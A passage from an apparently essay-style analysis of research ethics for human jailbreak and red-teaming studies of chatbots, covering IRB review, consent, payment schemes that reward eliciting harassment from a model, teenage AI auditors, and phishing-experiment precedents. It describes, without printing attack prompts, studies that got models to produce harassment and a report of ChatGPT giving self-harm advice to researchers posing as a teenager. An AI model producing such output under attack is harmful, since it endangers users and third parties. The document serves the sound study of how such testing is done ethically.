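These recommendations aren't binding, because SACHRP could only advise the Secretary of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). The committee also admitted that IRBs lacked a clear regulatory mandate to protect non-subjects. HHS terminated the committee, effective March 31, 2025. The advocacy group Public Citizen reports that the Office for Human Research Protections, the HHS office that oversees IRBs, has also shrunk to about 10 staff, down from about 40 at full strength. Boards may therefore wait a long time for official guidance on jailbreak studies.

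Still, as SACHRP pointed out, nothing in the regulation forbids a board to consider outsiders. The regulation also requires institutions to have procedures for promptly reporting unanticipated problems that involve risks to subjects "or others", so a board should at least hear about harm to an outsider after it happens. University officials can't approve a study that the IRB has rejected, but the regulation lets them block one it has approved, so a dean could stop the weapons version even if the IRB felt bound to let it through.

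Hausman doubts that IRBs should take on this role. Third parties don't consent and usually get nothing in return, so they need stricter protection than subjects do, and a committee that handles both groups may apply one standard to both. IRBs also review only research with human subjects, though research without subjects can pose the same danger to third parties. This objection is especially strong for jailbreaks, because a program can find a working attack without any participants. It would be strange for that study to get no review while a board spends weeks on a study in which a student typed the same prompt.

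It isn't clear who besides IRBs would review risks to third parties. At a 2021 workshop summarised in OHRP's *Review of Third-Party Research Risk* (2021), Hausman repeated his objections, then asked what other institution could do it. David Resnik, a bioethicist at the National Institutes of Health, warned that if IRBs didn't, university lawyers and risk managers would, and that they tend to protect the institution even if important research never happens.

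An older case that Hausman describes suggests a compromise. Surgeons at the University of Wisconsin wanted to give a dying patient a monkey's liver until a human one became available, which risked introducing a new disease into the human population. The IRB considered only the risk to the patient, but did so only after receiving assurances that others knew about the danger to the public. An IRB could handle the weapons version similarly by requiring proof that security specialists and the model's developer have looked at it.

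Canada's national policy gives boards a firmer basis for considering harm to people outside a study. According to SACHRP, the 2018 version of the Tri-Council Policy Statement, which three federal research funders publish jointly, acknowledges that "risk may involve harm to participants or others", including communities. A Canadian board worried about the weapons version could start from the policy's account of risk, while an American board has to argue that its regulation leaves room for the concern. The Canadian policy makes the subject harder to avoid, though it doesn't specify how much weight a board should give a stranger's safety.

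### Studies that escape review

The Common Rule applies to research that a federal agency conducts, supports or regulates, if the agency has adopted the rule. Nearly all American universities also apply it to the rest of their research on people, according to Shmueli and colleagues. A company that pays crowdworkers with its own money generally doesn't have to follow the rule, so the insults version could need a full board meeting at a university but only a manager's approval at a company.

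University studies that use crowdworkers often don't report ethics review either. Shmueli and colleagues found 703 papers that used crowdworkers at three leading language-technology conferences between 2015 and 2020, and only 14 mentioned IRB approval or an exemption. Some teams may have been reviewed without reporting it, but probably not hundreds. Practice may have improved since 2020, when conferences were only beginning to encourage ethics statements.

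Ethics boards can miss competitions because they may not start out as research. An organiser collects attacks to test models and award prizes, and someone later writes a paper about the results. If the entries are public, or the researchers receive them without names, the later analysis may be exempt as secondary research, and no board will have considered what the entrants went through. By the time an IRB approved the Bias-a-Thon study, it could protect the people the researchers wanted to interview but could not change what contestants had already done. Class assignments raise a similar problem, since a professor may have students attack a chatbot as coursework and only later decide to study the results. Some universities let the professor apply for permission at that point, and others require the professor to collect new data.

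The Common Rule's definition of research excludes authorised operational activities in support of intelligence, defence or other national security missions. A government agency might classify some of its own red-teaming as such an activity, even if it recruited amateurs.

Few things fill these gaps. One is Stanford's Ethics and Society Review, which requires AI researchers to address possible harm to society as a condition of funding. Hurley notes that it was modelled on a Microsoft programme. Funding review catches problems before anyone recruits a participant, and it considers the risks that an IRB may feel obliged to ignore. It does less to protect participants from the task itself. For that protection, people in company studies and contests depend mostly on what the organiser chooses to promise.

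Treating all crowdworkers as human subjects would close part of the gap, but Shmueli and colleagues worry that it would put universities at a disadvantage while companies carried on as before. They recommend that researchers apply the Belmont principles whether or not a board requires it. That is good advice, but it relies on the conscience of researchers, who most want the study to go ahead. Faster review of low-risk tasks would help more, because it would remove the main reason to avoid the board.

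Recent guidance for IRBs mostly addresses other kinds of AI study. In *Streamlining IRB Review of AI Human Subjects Research (AIHSR)*, Eto, Miller and colleagues (2026) recognise that AI shifts risk from research subjects to larger populations, and propose matching the review to a project's stage of development, but they focus on health care. The University of Michigan's *AI Use in Human Research Studies* covers AI that collects or analyses data or produces material for participants. In the talk *IRB Review of AI in Medical Research*, Chuan Huang (2026), a reviewer on Emory University's IRB, describes institutional approaches as still evolving.

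Northeastern University's *New Form* (2025) prompts researchers to explain AI risks such as bias and hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. These questions can fit a jailbreak study badly. In the weapons version, a false answer might be the safest one the chatbot could give. If a board's forms don't cover accurate answers, the Common Rule still allows the board to invite outside experts who can ask about them, though these experts may only advise, not vote.

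## Informed and voluntary consent

After a board approves a study, each participant still has to decide whether to take part. The Belmont Report divides valid consent into information, comprehension and voluntariness. People need to know what the study involves, understand it, and be free to refuse. Jailbreak studies have difficulty meeting the information requirement because nobody can say beforehand what a chatbot will write.

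### Agreeing to see something unpredictable

A consent form for a jailbreak study can only describe kinds of content, such as insults or sexual violence. Participants can still give informed consent to a category if it is narrow enough that even its worst content wouldn't come as a complete surprise, just as people who buy a ticket for a horror film agree to be frightened without knowing what will frighten them. The single content warning in the fake-news experiment probably met this standard. An honest warning to Anthropic's crowdworkers, however, would have had to cover almost everything a chatbot can write, so their consent would not have been very informed.

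Mild prompts can also have unexpected results. *Investigating Youth AI Auditing* (Solyst, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes a workshop where teenagers looked for faults in search and image tools. Two girls got results that were not shocking but that they could not have described in advance. One, aged 14, typed the first few words of an open-ended question into a search bar and felt uncomfortable when one suggested ending was about a wife yelling. The other, aged 16, tested an image generator for stereotypes about transgender women and found a different bias from the one she had imagined.

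People who are warned at the start must also predict how they will react to something they haven't seen. They can judge much better after the first vile reply, so there is good reason to ask them again whether they want to continue. The Common Rule similarly requires researchers, where appropriate, to promise to tell subjects about significant new findings that might affect their willingness to continue. The drafters presumably had medical trials in mind, but the same reasoning applies here.

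People click through repeated consent notices without reading them, and frequent reminders that they may quit can skew a study of when novices give up. Researchers can reasonably compromise by keeping a stop button on the screen throughout and asking participants to renew consent only at natural breaks or when the output becomes much more harmful. A short study with a narrow, mild target probably doesn't need renewed consent.

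### Two experiments that paid for harassment

The best evidence on how payment affects ordinary attackers comes from *Safe and Effective Human-AI Systems* (Walter, 2026), an economics dissertation at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. It reports two experiments that Walter ran with Dominik Rehse and Sebastian Valet in April and July 2025. The team recruited 521 and 554 people in the United States through Prolific, a platform where researchers find paid participants. In each of three chats, participants tried to make a language model produce harassing text on any topic they liked. The team chose Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, an old model with loose safeguards, to get enough successes to compare.

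Software scored every reply as it came in. An OpenAI moderation tool rated how harassing the reply was, from 0 to 1. A second score measured novelty, or how much the reply differed in meaning from the most similar reply the same experimental group had already produced in other chats. The team wanted to know whether paying for novelty would stop people from all finding the same weaknesses.

Everyone received a fixed payment plus a bonus for the best-scoring reply in each chat. For a randomly chosen control group, the bonus was a set amount multiplied by the harassment score. For the other group, the team also multiplied the bonus by the novelty score and showed participants both scores.

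Multiplying by a novelty score below 1 cuts people's pay, which might make them try less hard. The second experiment moved the novelty scale from 0–1 to 1–2 so that the novelty group would earn at least as much as the control group for the same harassment. A reply that scores 0.8 for harassment and sits halfway up the novelty scale would earn 0.8 of the set amount in the control group, 0.4 in the first experiment's novelty group and 1.2 in the second's.

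| Experiment and group | Bonus formula | Harassment | Novelty | Harassment × novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, control | harassment | 0.222 | 0.370 | 0.092 |
| First, novelty | harassment × novelty (0–1) | 0.160 | 0.374 | 0.072 |
| Second, control | harassment | 0.241 | 0.354 | 0.097 |
| Second, novelty | harassment × novelty (1–2) | 0.187 | 0.358 | 0.079 |

All averages in the table put novelty on the 0–1 scale and use the reply with the highest combined score from each chat. Paying for novelty backfired, leaving novelty about the same and reducing harassment in both experiments (p = 0.005 and 0.016). Walter also describes the drop in the combined score as statistically significant in both, but that's generous, since the two-sided p-values were 0.050 and 0.074.

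Among clearly harassing replies, those from the novelty group were usually more novel, so the incentive may have worked for people who could manage both goals. This comparison is weaker than the main one because it includes only the successes, so the groups compared are no longer the result of random assignment alone.

In both experiments, the better-performing half of the participants produced nearly all the novel harassment. Walter concludes that organizers of such exercises should focus more on recruiting skilled people than on designing bonuses. This approach also has an ethical advantage, because it would spare hundreds of ordinary participants a session of trying to make a chatbot produce abuse with little success.

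The team had ethical approval from the German Association of Experimental Economic Research. The team admitted only people who had told Prolific they were willing to join studies that "may contain harmful, graphic or upsetting content" (Rehse, Valet and Walter, 2025, *Testing Novelty Incentives in Human Red Teaming*, an earlier draft of the chapter). Participants could end each chat whenever they wanted.

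The screening question is useful, but it's a weak basis for consent to this task. People answer Prolific's screening questions about studies in general, possibly long before they see a particular one. The question also concerns content that a study may contain, and someone willing to come across abuse may not be willing to spend half an hour prompting an AI to produce it.

The software could easily have supported renewed consent. It scored each reply before the participant saw it, so it could have hidden the worst replies behind a warning. Participants would still have known from the score alone how well they had done.

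### What participants need to understand

Walter's participants had to answer five questions about the scoring and the bonus before they could start. The Belmont Report suggests using such tests to check that people have understood the risks. With little extra effort, a researcher who already has a quiz could add a question about who will read the participant's messages.

Rehse and colleagues could see every message on their website. They also sent the messages to OpenAI's services, first to measure novelty and later to have a model classify them. The model detected hate speech in the participants' own messages in 37% to 48% of chats, depending on the group. The transcripts would look terrible to an employer who didn't know that the participants were doing a job. Neither the dissertation nor the draft mentions telling participants about OpenAI's part in the study, though the instructions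 or a consent form may have covered it.

Participants should also know how researchers might reuse their transcripts. Someone who tried half-heartedly and gave up might object if their prompt later became a successful attack, as happened with hundreds of prompts in the fake-news experiment. When a study collects identifiable information, the Common Rule requires the consent form to tell people whether researchers may remove the identifiers and reuse the information without asking again. In a jailbreak study, the form should add that reuse could include attacking other models.

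Withdrawal has limits that participants won't expect. Researchers can't find and delete one person's transcript if they have stored it without an identifier. In the Walter experiments, each reply also joined the pool that determined other people's novelty scores, so deleting it later couldn't have undone its effect on their pay. A consent form should state the date or stage after which withdrawing no longer removes a person's data.

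Account penalties are easier to deal with. A chatbot company may suspend someone who appears to be breaking its terms of service, and a participant who uses the same account for work could lose a lot for a small payment. Walter's participants typed into the researchers' own website, so they didn't have to risk their own accounts. Researchers who can't arrange this should tell participants about the risk before they log in.

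Researchers don't have to tell participants everything. Rehse and colleagues didn't tell participants that another group had a different bonus formula. This is ordinary in a randomised experiment and milder than deliberate deception, because every participant knew the formula for their own pay. It would have been much worse not to tell participants about the logging, since that could affect them after the study.

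### Too much money, or too little

Payment can undermine voluntariness in two ways that people often confuse. *Undue inducement* is an offer so attractive that it leads someone to ignore risks or do things they would otherwise refuse. The Belmont Report describes it as "an excessive, unwarranted, inappropriate or improper reward". *Exploitation* is taking unfair advantage of someone, typically by giving them too little for what they contribute or endure. An exploited worker may understand the deal fully and accept it because the alternatives are worse. The usual remedies conflict, since lowering the pay makes an offer less tempting and raising it makes the offer fairer.

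The Walter experiments show why an hourly rate doesn't settle whether pay was too low or an undue inducement. Average pay was £6.41 an hour in the first experiment and £9.79 in the second. Walter calls both "well above" Prolific's minimum of £6.00, but £6.41 is only 7% above it. If bonuses made up much of that average, participants who elicited little harassment may have earned less than the minimum. The case for undue inducement depends on the bonus, which grew with the severity of the abuse, since £6.41 an hour is not excessive.

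Participants whose scruples kept them from asking for racist abuse, or made them stop at a mild insult, gave up part of the bonus. The scheme's one merit was that nobody could earn more by collecting abusive replies, since only one reply per chat counted. But the same rule rewarded people for making that reply more abusive.

Whether such payments actually push people past limits they would otherwise keep is unknown. Every participant in both experiments could earn more by eliciting more harassment, so there was no group on flat pay to compare them with. Some of the results still bear on the question:

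- The bonus formula was associated with what people typed. The control group used hate speech in 46% of chats in the first experiment, compared with 37% in the novelty group. In the second experiment the figures were 48% and 38%. But the groups also saw different scores and had tasks of different difficulty, so money may not be the reason.
- A bigger reward seems to have done little. Going by the average scores, the novelty group's bonuses should have more than tripled between the experiments, because the formula had become so much more generous. Its average harassment score rose by 0.027. The control group's rose by 0.019 with no change in the formula.
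- Half the participants contributed almost nothing. Walter attributes this to a lack of skill, but people who were unwilling to ask for anything vile would have had the same low scores.

The small effect of higher pay is mildly reassuring, but it doesn't show that people kept to their limits, because they may have tried to go further and failed. Researchers could test this better by asking people beforehand which requests they would refuse to make, randomly assigning them to flat pay or a bonus for success, and counting how many made requests they had said they would refuse to make. An ethics board could allow this for requests for rude jokes. It would find more harmful requests harder to approve, because the study would be trying to get people to violate their own limits for money, which is what makes the payment objectionable.

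In the meantime, researchers can avoid most of the problem. The simplest way is to pay participants for their time, as Hong and colleagues did in their biology trial. Researchers who want bonuses to make participants try harder, because real attackers are strongly motivated, could offer them for clear notes on each attempt, or stop the bonus from growing once a reply is moderately harassing. With this cap, participants earn nothing more by eliciting worse replies, and a team that only needs to know whether the safeguard fails loses little.

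None of this deals with exploitation, which language technology researchers have tended to treat as the only issue. Shmueli and colleagues found that researchers in the field generally believed fair pay left no further ethical concerns. Yet only 122 of the 703 papers they examined discussed payment at all, and many of those focused more on what the dataset had cost. Experts can be underpaid as well. Gillespie and colleagues note that AI companies have compensated outside specialists with job opportunities, credits for using their models, or bragging rights. A well-paid specialist can probably afford to accept bragging rights, but a crowdworker who needs money for rent can't.

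### Who gets asked

An offer that is fair to one person may be hard for another to refuse, so the choice of participants affects consent as well as justice. The most obvious example is crowdworkers, who are easy to reach and used to accepting small tasks. Those who need the money may agree to a task that a richer person would turn down. Gillespie and colleagues add that when companies outsource red-teaming to a scattered workforce, the work becomes harder to trace and labour protections become harder to assert. Higher flat pay helps these workers, as does offering them an equally paid task with harmless content, so they can refuse the unpleasant one without losing income.

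Students may worry less about money than about annoying the professor who grades them. The professor can reduce the pressure to take part by having a colleague recruit students and by not finding out who took part until grades are submitted. If the exercise earns course credit, students who decline should be able to earn the same credit through another task of the same length.

Members of targeted groups are a harder case. Their experience is often a good reason to recruit them, but *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) notes that red-teaming also tests the human evaluators themselves by repeatedly exposing them to harmful output. Gillespie and colleagues warn that asking marginalised people to elaborate on their own marginalisation can easily become transactional.

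A sensible rule is that researchers may invite people because of their knowledge but shouldn't assign them abuse about themselves. This rule is hard to follow because participants may choose such topics on their own. In the teenagers' workshop, a 15-minute lesson on AI bias raised the share of prompts about identity from 11% to 48%. Several participants, including one who was Muslim and one who was African American, drew on their own identities without being told to. A researcher who gives a similar lesson should expect the same and tell participants about this when asking for consent.

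### Teenagers as testers

The Belmont Report says researchers should generally prefer adults to children as subjects. Under American rules for federally funded research, a parent normally has to give permission and the child has to *assent*, which means actually agreeing and not merely failing to object. If a study offers a child no direct benefit and poses more than minimal risk, a board can approve it only if the increase is minor and the research concerns the child's own disorder or condition. Any other such study needs the approval of the Secretary of HHS. A jailbreak study with more than minimal risk therefore has almost no chance of recruiting children under these rules.

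Solyst and colleagues came about as close to informed and voluntary consent as a careful researcher could. They recruited 17 teenagers aged 13 to 17 through fliers at community centres and after-school science and technology programmes, and paid them $10 an hour for a two-hour workshop that an IRB had approved. They asked the teenagers to "break" an image generator, Google's image search and its search suggestions, which meant getting a tool to produce something they disagreed with or thought was wrong or potentially harmful. All the teenagers succeeded, and the researchers agreed with all 32 worksheet entries that claimed a success.

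The study had good safeguards for participants. The researchers excluded anyone under 13, the minimum age for using the tools. They told participants not to enter personal information or anything inappropriate for school, recorded the laptop screens without sound, and discussed the results with the group afterwards. Pay didn't depend on how bad the output was. Only 2.8% of the problems the teenagers identified involved inappropriate content. The account of recruitment and the workshop doesn't mention parental permission or assent, though the IRB would normally have required both.

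The rule that prompts must be school-appropriate makes this study easy to defend, but it also made the study an audit of ordinary behaviour rather than an attack on safeguards. A teenager who follows the rule can find out that an image generator draws entrepreneurs as white men, but not whether a chatbot will explain to a 14-year-old how to self-harm. If the researchers had dropped the rule and asked teenagers to test for self-harm content, the same consent procedure would have been badly inadequate, and it's doubtful that any procedure would have been good enough.

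Adults can take a child's place in tests of how chatbots treat children. A chatbot's responses usually depend on the user's apparent age, so involving a real child adds little except risk. Education Week (2025) reported that researchers posing as a teenager received advice on self-harm from ChatGPT within two minutes. The project behind *Red-Teaming GenAI Chatbots* (2026) tested chatbots in May 2025 and again in May 2026 through accounts presented as belonging to 13- to 15-year-olds.

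*A Systematic Literature Review of Generative AI Risks and Harms for Youth* (2026) examined 95 articles and found that researchers have rarely studied how young people might use generative AI to harm others. Adults pretending to be 14 can't fill that gap, because they can only guess what a 14-year-old would try. Researchers could keep a study with young people within minimal risk by starting with interviews, or by asking participants to get a model to reveal a harmless secret.

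*Beyond "I Can't Help With That"* (2026), a study of how child-safety experts evaluate chatbots, points out that requiring parental permission can skew a sample, with the young people at highest risk the least likely to appear. A parent who neglects a child, for example, may never return the form. American rules let a review board waive parental permission when it wouldn't reasonably protect the children concerned, as with abused or neglected children, if something else protects them instead. A waiver makes sense for a survey but much less sense for red-teaming, where it would give the most vulnerable children the least supervised access to the worst material.

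Seeking a parent's permission can also expose a child's private information to that parent. One workshop participant drew on being trans, and a parent who read that participant's log might have learned something the child hadn't chosen to tell them. Before either the parent or the child agrees, researchers should decide who may see the transcripts and tell both the same thing. They should also explain the exceptions, such as a sign that the child is in danger, because a teenager who expects complete secrecy hasn't understood what they are agreeing to.

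## Deception in phishing experiments

*Phishing* means sending messages that seem to come from someone trustworthy, to get people to reveal passwords or other sensitive information. Researchers have studied it by sending fake phishing messages to people who, unlike those who join a jailbreak study, didn't know they were in a study. Ethics boards have allowed some of these experiments to run without participants' consent, so a researcher who wants to skip consent in a jailbreak study may cite them as a precedent.

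### The Indiana University experiment

*Social Phishing* (Jagatic, Johnson and colleagues, 2005) tested how much more dangerous phishing becomes when the attacker knows who a person's friends are. The team ran the experiment at Indiana University in April 2005, as a project for a course on web mining. A program quickly collected tens of thousands of friendships that people had posted on social network sites. The team then checked the names against the university's address book, because its approval covered only the university's own students, and picked students aged 18 to 24 who had disclosed a lot about themselves.

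Each student in the main group received an email that appeared to come from a friend. The email linked to a page that asked for the student's university username and password, although the page's address clearly didn't belong to the university. A control group got the same message from an invented person with a university email address. The researchers counted only students who entered a real password, which they checked against the university's login system without storing it.

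The message from a friend fooled 349 of 487 students (72%), and the message from a stranger fooled 15 of 94 (16%). Students who entered a password saw a false notice that the server was overloaded. Some came back and entered it again, a few of them more than 80 times. The team also tried a third message that seemed to have passed through a group of friends, but a coding error sent it out under the wrong name. It fooled 53% of the 260 students who received it, but the team couldn't use that result to answer its question, so deceiving these students achieved very little.

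The university's ethics board, called the Human Subjects Committee, treated the project as two studies. It found the collection of public data exempt and put the phishing through full review. It then waived consent, which the Common Rule allowed on four conditions:

- The study poses no more than minimal risk.
- The waiver won't adversely affect the subjects' rights and welfare.
- The researchers couldn't practicably do the study without it.
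- Subjects receive relevant information afterwards, where appropriate.

The current rule keeps all four and adds one about identifiable information. Peter Finn, the psychologist who chaired the committee, told the Indiana Daily Student that the committee had expected some people to be upset, but he thought "there's an awful lot of learning that will go on for everybody".

After three days the team emailed everyone involved, explained the experiment and linked to an anonymous blog for comments. There were 1,731 participants, including 810 whose names the researchers had used as fake senders. Thirty people complained to the campus support centre and seven asked the team to exclude them, which it did. According to the published version of *Social Phishing* (2007), most of the 440 posts on the blog were supportive.

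These figures are less reassuring than they look. Anyone could post on the blog, and a link from the technology site Slashdot brought in outsiders, some of whom wrote offensive replies to students who had complained. Early on, when the blog had a little over 40 comments, the Indiana Daily Student's *Students go 'phishing' for user info* described most of them as furious. Embarrassed people also had a reason to keep quiet, and nobody on the blog admitted to falling for the message, although hundreds of students had.

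The critics called the study unethical or illegal, and some wanted the researchers fired or prosecuted. Others thought the team had broken into their email accounts. One student whose name the team had used found out from a friend and called the university's computer support, which told her it might be a virus. The support staff apparently hadn't known about the experiment, although Jagatic and colleagues write that they coordinated closely with the university's IT policy and security offices. The head of IT security told the student newspaper that the researchers probably wanted the support centre to react as it normally would.

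### How Finn and Jakobsson defend the waiver

Finn and Markus Jakobsson, the experiment's faculty adviser, later wrote *Designing and conducting phishing experiments* (2007), which discusses consent, deception, debriefing, risk and privacy from the point of view of both an ethics board and the researchers who apply to it. They admit that deceiving people without any consent challenges respect for persons, but answer that federal rules allow it under the conditions above and that neither deception nor a waiver of consent counts as violating a personal right. They also argue that, as long as the researchers keep any information secure, a fake attack is less risky than the real ones internet users commonly face anyway.

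The computer scientist John Aycock and the philosopher John Sullins call this the "no worse off" defence. In *Why “No Worse Off” is Worse Off*, they object that it sets a very low bar, and that researchers judge whether subjects are worse off without ever asking them. The comparison with real attacks is also a bit odd, because students in the experiment received the university's phishing in addition to the usual criminal phishing.

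Finn and Jakobsson are probably right about the regulation, because one more phishing email that steals nothing is close to what people meet in daily life. But a low-risk study can still be disrespectful, and the students who complained did so because they felt used by their own university, not because of the size of the risk.

### Resnik and Finn's argument

Finn returned to the subject with the bioethicist David Resnik in *Ethics and Phishing Experiments* (2018). Their argument goes roughly like this:

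1. Phishing does a lot of damage, and realistic experiments produce knowledge that helps to prevent it.
2. A realistic experiment has to deceive people and can't ask for their informed consent first.
3. Researchers may do this if they minimise the risks, protect privacy and confidentiality, let people opt out beforehand, and debrief them afterwards.

It follows that phishing experiments without consent can be ethical. Each premise is plausible, but some need more qualification than others.

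Experts disagree about whether secrecy is necessary. In *University sets lure to find depths of online security threats*, an Associated Press report in The EDU Ledger, the research ethicist Celia Fisher says there is no way to get this information without deceiving people. Lorrie Cranor, who ran an anti-phishing group at Carnegie Mellon, says controlled laboratory studies can be just as useful. Both may be right about different questions. Laboratory studies can show which advice helps people spot a fake, but not how many people will click on one when they are busy with something else.

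*Designing Ethical Phishing Experiments* (Jakobsson and Ratkiewicz, 2006) discusses a test in which people recognised 83% of phishing emails but only 52% of genuine ones. Jakobsson and Ratkiewicz think the participants were suspicious of everything because they knew it was a test, which would make phishing look less dangerous than it is. In *ethical phishing experiments have to lie?*, a post on the blog of the internet research centre CAIDA, kc (2009) asks what would be wrong with a low estimate if it is alarming enough to act on. That is a good reply when the aim is to convince policymakers that phishing matters, but it works less well for comparing two countermeasures, because suspicious participants might do well with either.

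Researchers can satisfy the condition about risk more easily than the Indiana experiment suggests. Jakobsson and Ratkiewicz designed a study of users of an online auction site so that anyone they fooled would log in to the genuine site. They could therefore measure their success rate, which averaged 11%, without obtaining a password. In the Indiana experiment, students typed real passwords into the researchers' page. The Associated Press reported that the university's phishing experiments did not use encryption, in order to mirror real conditions. This presumably left a small chance that someone else could intercept a password.

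Other precautions take almost no effort. *To Deceive or Not to Deceive! Ethical Questions in Phishing Research* (Salah El-Din, 2012) recommends warning support staff and keeping the fake message to a simple request, with nothing coercive that might frighten people. In a recent experiment at a Norwegian hospital (*Cognitive Dissonance–Based Priming Intervention*), the researchers notified administrators before they started. The Indiana team could also have avoided the end of the semester, when students were already under stress.

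Privacy is more complicated because the students had posted their friendships publicly. That is a good reason to let researchers read the information, but a much weaker reason to let them use it to impersonate someone's friend. The 810 people whose names were used as senders were involved only because they had friends online, and some of them spent time worrying about a virus they didn't have. A review board should count them as people the study affects, and any opt-out should cover them too.

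Researchers can let people opt out of a phishing experiment without warning them just before the message or describing it exactly. This matters because the opt-out seems to be the condition most likely to spoil the experiment, since a warning about phishing would put everyone on guard. A university could announce in September that researchers may test how students respond to online messages at some point that year, and include a link to opt out. As kc points out, people would probably behave differently if they knew researchers were watching them for the next hour, but it's less clear that they would do so for a whole year.

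An opt-out could also bias the results if the most careful people leave. At Indiana, only seven of the 1,731 participants asked to be excluded, even after they learned what had happened. If similarly few had opted out in advance, the 72% figure would hardly have changed. An opt-out is worth having for the people who use it, but not opting out isn't the same as volunteering. A vague notice preserves realism largely because people ignore or forget it, and someone who never read it hasn't agreed to take part.

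Finn had doubts about debriefing before he wrote with Resnik. He and Jakobsson suggested that people are so used to phishing that a fake attack won't upset them if they never learn it was fake, but that a debriefing might. They thought this could partly justify not debriefing participants. Their argument has some merit, since much of the anger at Indiana followed the debriefing email. Oregon State University's *Research Involving Deception* uses the term "inflicted insight" for things people learn about themselves that they may not have wanted to know, such as how easily a friend's name can get them to hand over a password.

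kc replies that this amounts to deceiving people completely because they would object to the deception if they heard about it. That seems right. People can't complain about an experiment they never learn of, so silence also destroys the evidence about how much they minded. And debriefing relieves some distress as well as causing it, because the borrowed senders needed somebody to tell them that their computers were fine. Boards can make exceptions. Oregon State gives the example of a student whom researchers selected for some negative characteristic, who might be hurt by hearing why.

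*Honesty in Human Subject Research* lists the purposes of debriefing as removing false beliefs, easing distress, justifying the deception and letting people withdraw their data. It also points out that nobody can consent to a deception retrospectively, so debriefing can't supply the missing consent. People can still decide afterwards whether researchers may use their data, and Salah El-Din recommends asking them.

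With these qualifications, Resnik and Finn's conditions are a decent standard for a study that steals nothing. The Indiana experiment would not have met it, because students could not opt out beforehand.

### Fake phishing at work

Many employers now send fake phishing emails to their staff and show a short lesson to anyone who clicks. They hope people will learn from the experience, which is the benefit Finn's committee expected.

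Employees don't seem to learn much from phishing training. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, analysed a randomised trial at UC San Diego Health that sent ten different fake phishing emails to more than 19,500 employees over eight months in 2023. One group received no training, and four others each received a different kind. Training reduced the average failure rate by only 2%. The wording of the email mattered far more, since some messages fooled 1–2% of recipients and others more than 30%.

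The effect was small partly because only people who clicked got a lesson, typically about 10% of staff in each campaign. More than half of the training sessions ended within 10 seconds. People who completed interactive lessons were 19% less likely to click on a later message, but they may have been more conscientious to begin with. Ho and colleagues also cite a 15-month study of 14,000 employees at another organisation, which found no benefit and some signs of harm.

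The training's small effect weakens the educational case for deceiving people, though in a way it strengthens the scientific one. Without a realistic trial that had an untrained control group, nobody would know how little the training achieved. The control group got nothing in return for being deceived, and those who clicked saw an ordinary error page that didn't mention phishing.

Damage to trust is harder to measure. Tribune Publishing, an American newspaper company, caused public outrage when it sent staff fake emails promising bonuses of $5,000 to $10,000 after years of layoffs and pay cuts. *What Makes Phishing Simulation Campaigns (Un)Acceptable?*, by Schwab, Nussbaum and colleagues, tested which features people object to by asking 793 people in the UK to rate the acceptability of one of 16 hypothetical campaigns from 1 to 10.

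| Feature of the campaign | Change in acceptability |
|---|---|
| Employees gave consent beforehand | +0.90 |
| The email promised more money | −0.47 |
| Anyone who clicked got training | No significant change |
| Anyone who clicked had an interview with the employer | −1.64 |
| Anyone who clicked lost their job | −3.37 |

These opinions are about hypothetical campaigns, so they don't show how much trust a real one destroys. Ho and colleagues mention interview studies in which staff viewed the exercises favourably, although people who resented them may not have volunteered. Still, employees seem to learn little from being surprised, so an employer loses little by asking for consent. Of the 179 people in Schwab and colleagues' study who had been through a simulation at work, 64% had received no notice of it.

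Employers who insist on running phishing tests without warning can still treat their staff well afterwards. In *Informing, simulating experience, or both*, a field experiment on ministry employees, the researchers debriefed everyone the next day. They explained how they had protected people's privacy and promised that nobody would face consequences for entering personal details.

### Targets and attackers

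Participants in a phishing experiment don't know that they are the targets of an attack. Researchers can't hide the attack from participants in a jailbreak study, who carry it out themselves and have to be told that their task is to break a chatbot's rules.

This removes the main reason for waiving consent. Consent can be waived only if the research couldn't practicably be done without the waiver, and a researcher who can give someone instructions can also give them a consent form. The Belmont Report, which Salah El-Din quotes on this point, distinguishes cases where disclosure would invalidate the research from cases where it would only inconvenience the investigator. Jailbreak studies normally fall into the second group.

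Asking for consent probably distorts the results here too, because people who know they are being observed may hold back or show off. But most of the distortion comes from the assignment itself, because participants would know that a researcher had asked them to attack a chatbot even if nobody had asked them to sign anything.

The phishing precedent applies more closely to a study that doesn't recruit attackers. Suppose a company secretly weakened its chatbot's safeguards for some regular customers to see what they would ask for. Telling them would ruin the experiment, as it would in a phishing study. However, these customers might receive harmful replies without having agreed to that risk, and a review board would struggle to classify the study as minimal risk. A researcher interested in natural behaviour would do better to start with existing conversations that users have agreed to share.

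Most of the other protections carry over in some form:

| In a phishing experiment | In a jailbreak study |
|---|---|
| Obtain no real passwords | Choose a harmless target |
| Keep secret who clicked | Keep secret who typed what |
| Let people opt out beforehand | Get their consent |
| Tell people they were deceived | Explain the study and what to do with anything they obtained |
| Warn support staff | Warn whoever may have to deal with reports of misuse |

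Debriefing differs the most between phishing and jailbreak studies. Researchers can tell a phishing subject that the friend's message was fake and that nothing was stolen. A jailbreak participant has no such false belief to correct, and may feel uneasy about something they did on purpose. As part of debriefing after a deception, Oregon State advises researchers to convince people that their behaviour owed more to the experimental situation than to their character. This is good advice for jailbreak studies too. Researchers should tell a participant who was good at getting racist abuse from a chatbot that they did it at the researchers' request.

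### Hidden purposes and faked replies

A jailbreak study can deceive participants about what it measures even if they sign a consent form. Suppose a team says it is testing a chatbot's safeguards, but it mainly wants to know how long novices persist. Leaving out part of the truth like this is called *incomplete disclosure*. Few participants would mind, and the consent form could say that the researchers will withhold some information about the research question until the end of the study, as Oregon State suggests.

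Suppose the team's real aim is to measure how readily each participant will type something racist. The University of Arizona's *Deception and Incomplete Disclosure* (2024) describes a close parallel, a survey that claims to be about fictional job applicants but measures the respondent's own tendency to discriminate. Many people who would agree to test a chatbot would refuse to have their prejudices tested. Oregon State's guidance generally rules out deception when people might have declined to take part if they had known the true purpose. A board that follows it should require the team to disclose what it is studying, even if that makes participants more guarded.

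Faked replies are a harder case because the deception is meant to protect people. A team could write harmless text that looks like dangerous instructions and have the chatbot produce it whenever a participant's attempt seems good enough. No participant would obtain real instructions or leave with a jailbreak they had seen work on a real model. The team could also show everyone the same reply, which would make participants' reactions easier to compare.

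But participants given fake instructions would believe they had obtained something dangerous. Some might feel guilty or frightened, and others might proudly tell their friends. Participants in Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments also believed they were hurting someone when they weren't, and Oregon State lists these experiments among the studies that revealed the risks of deception. Fake instructions could also hurt somebody who tried to follow them, so the text would have to be useless as well as false.

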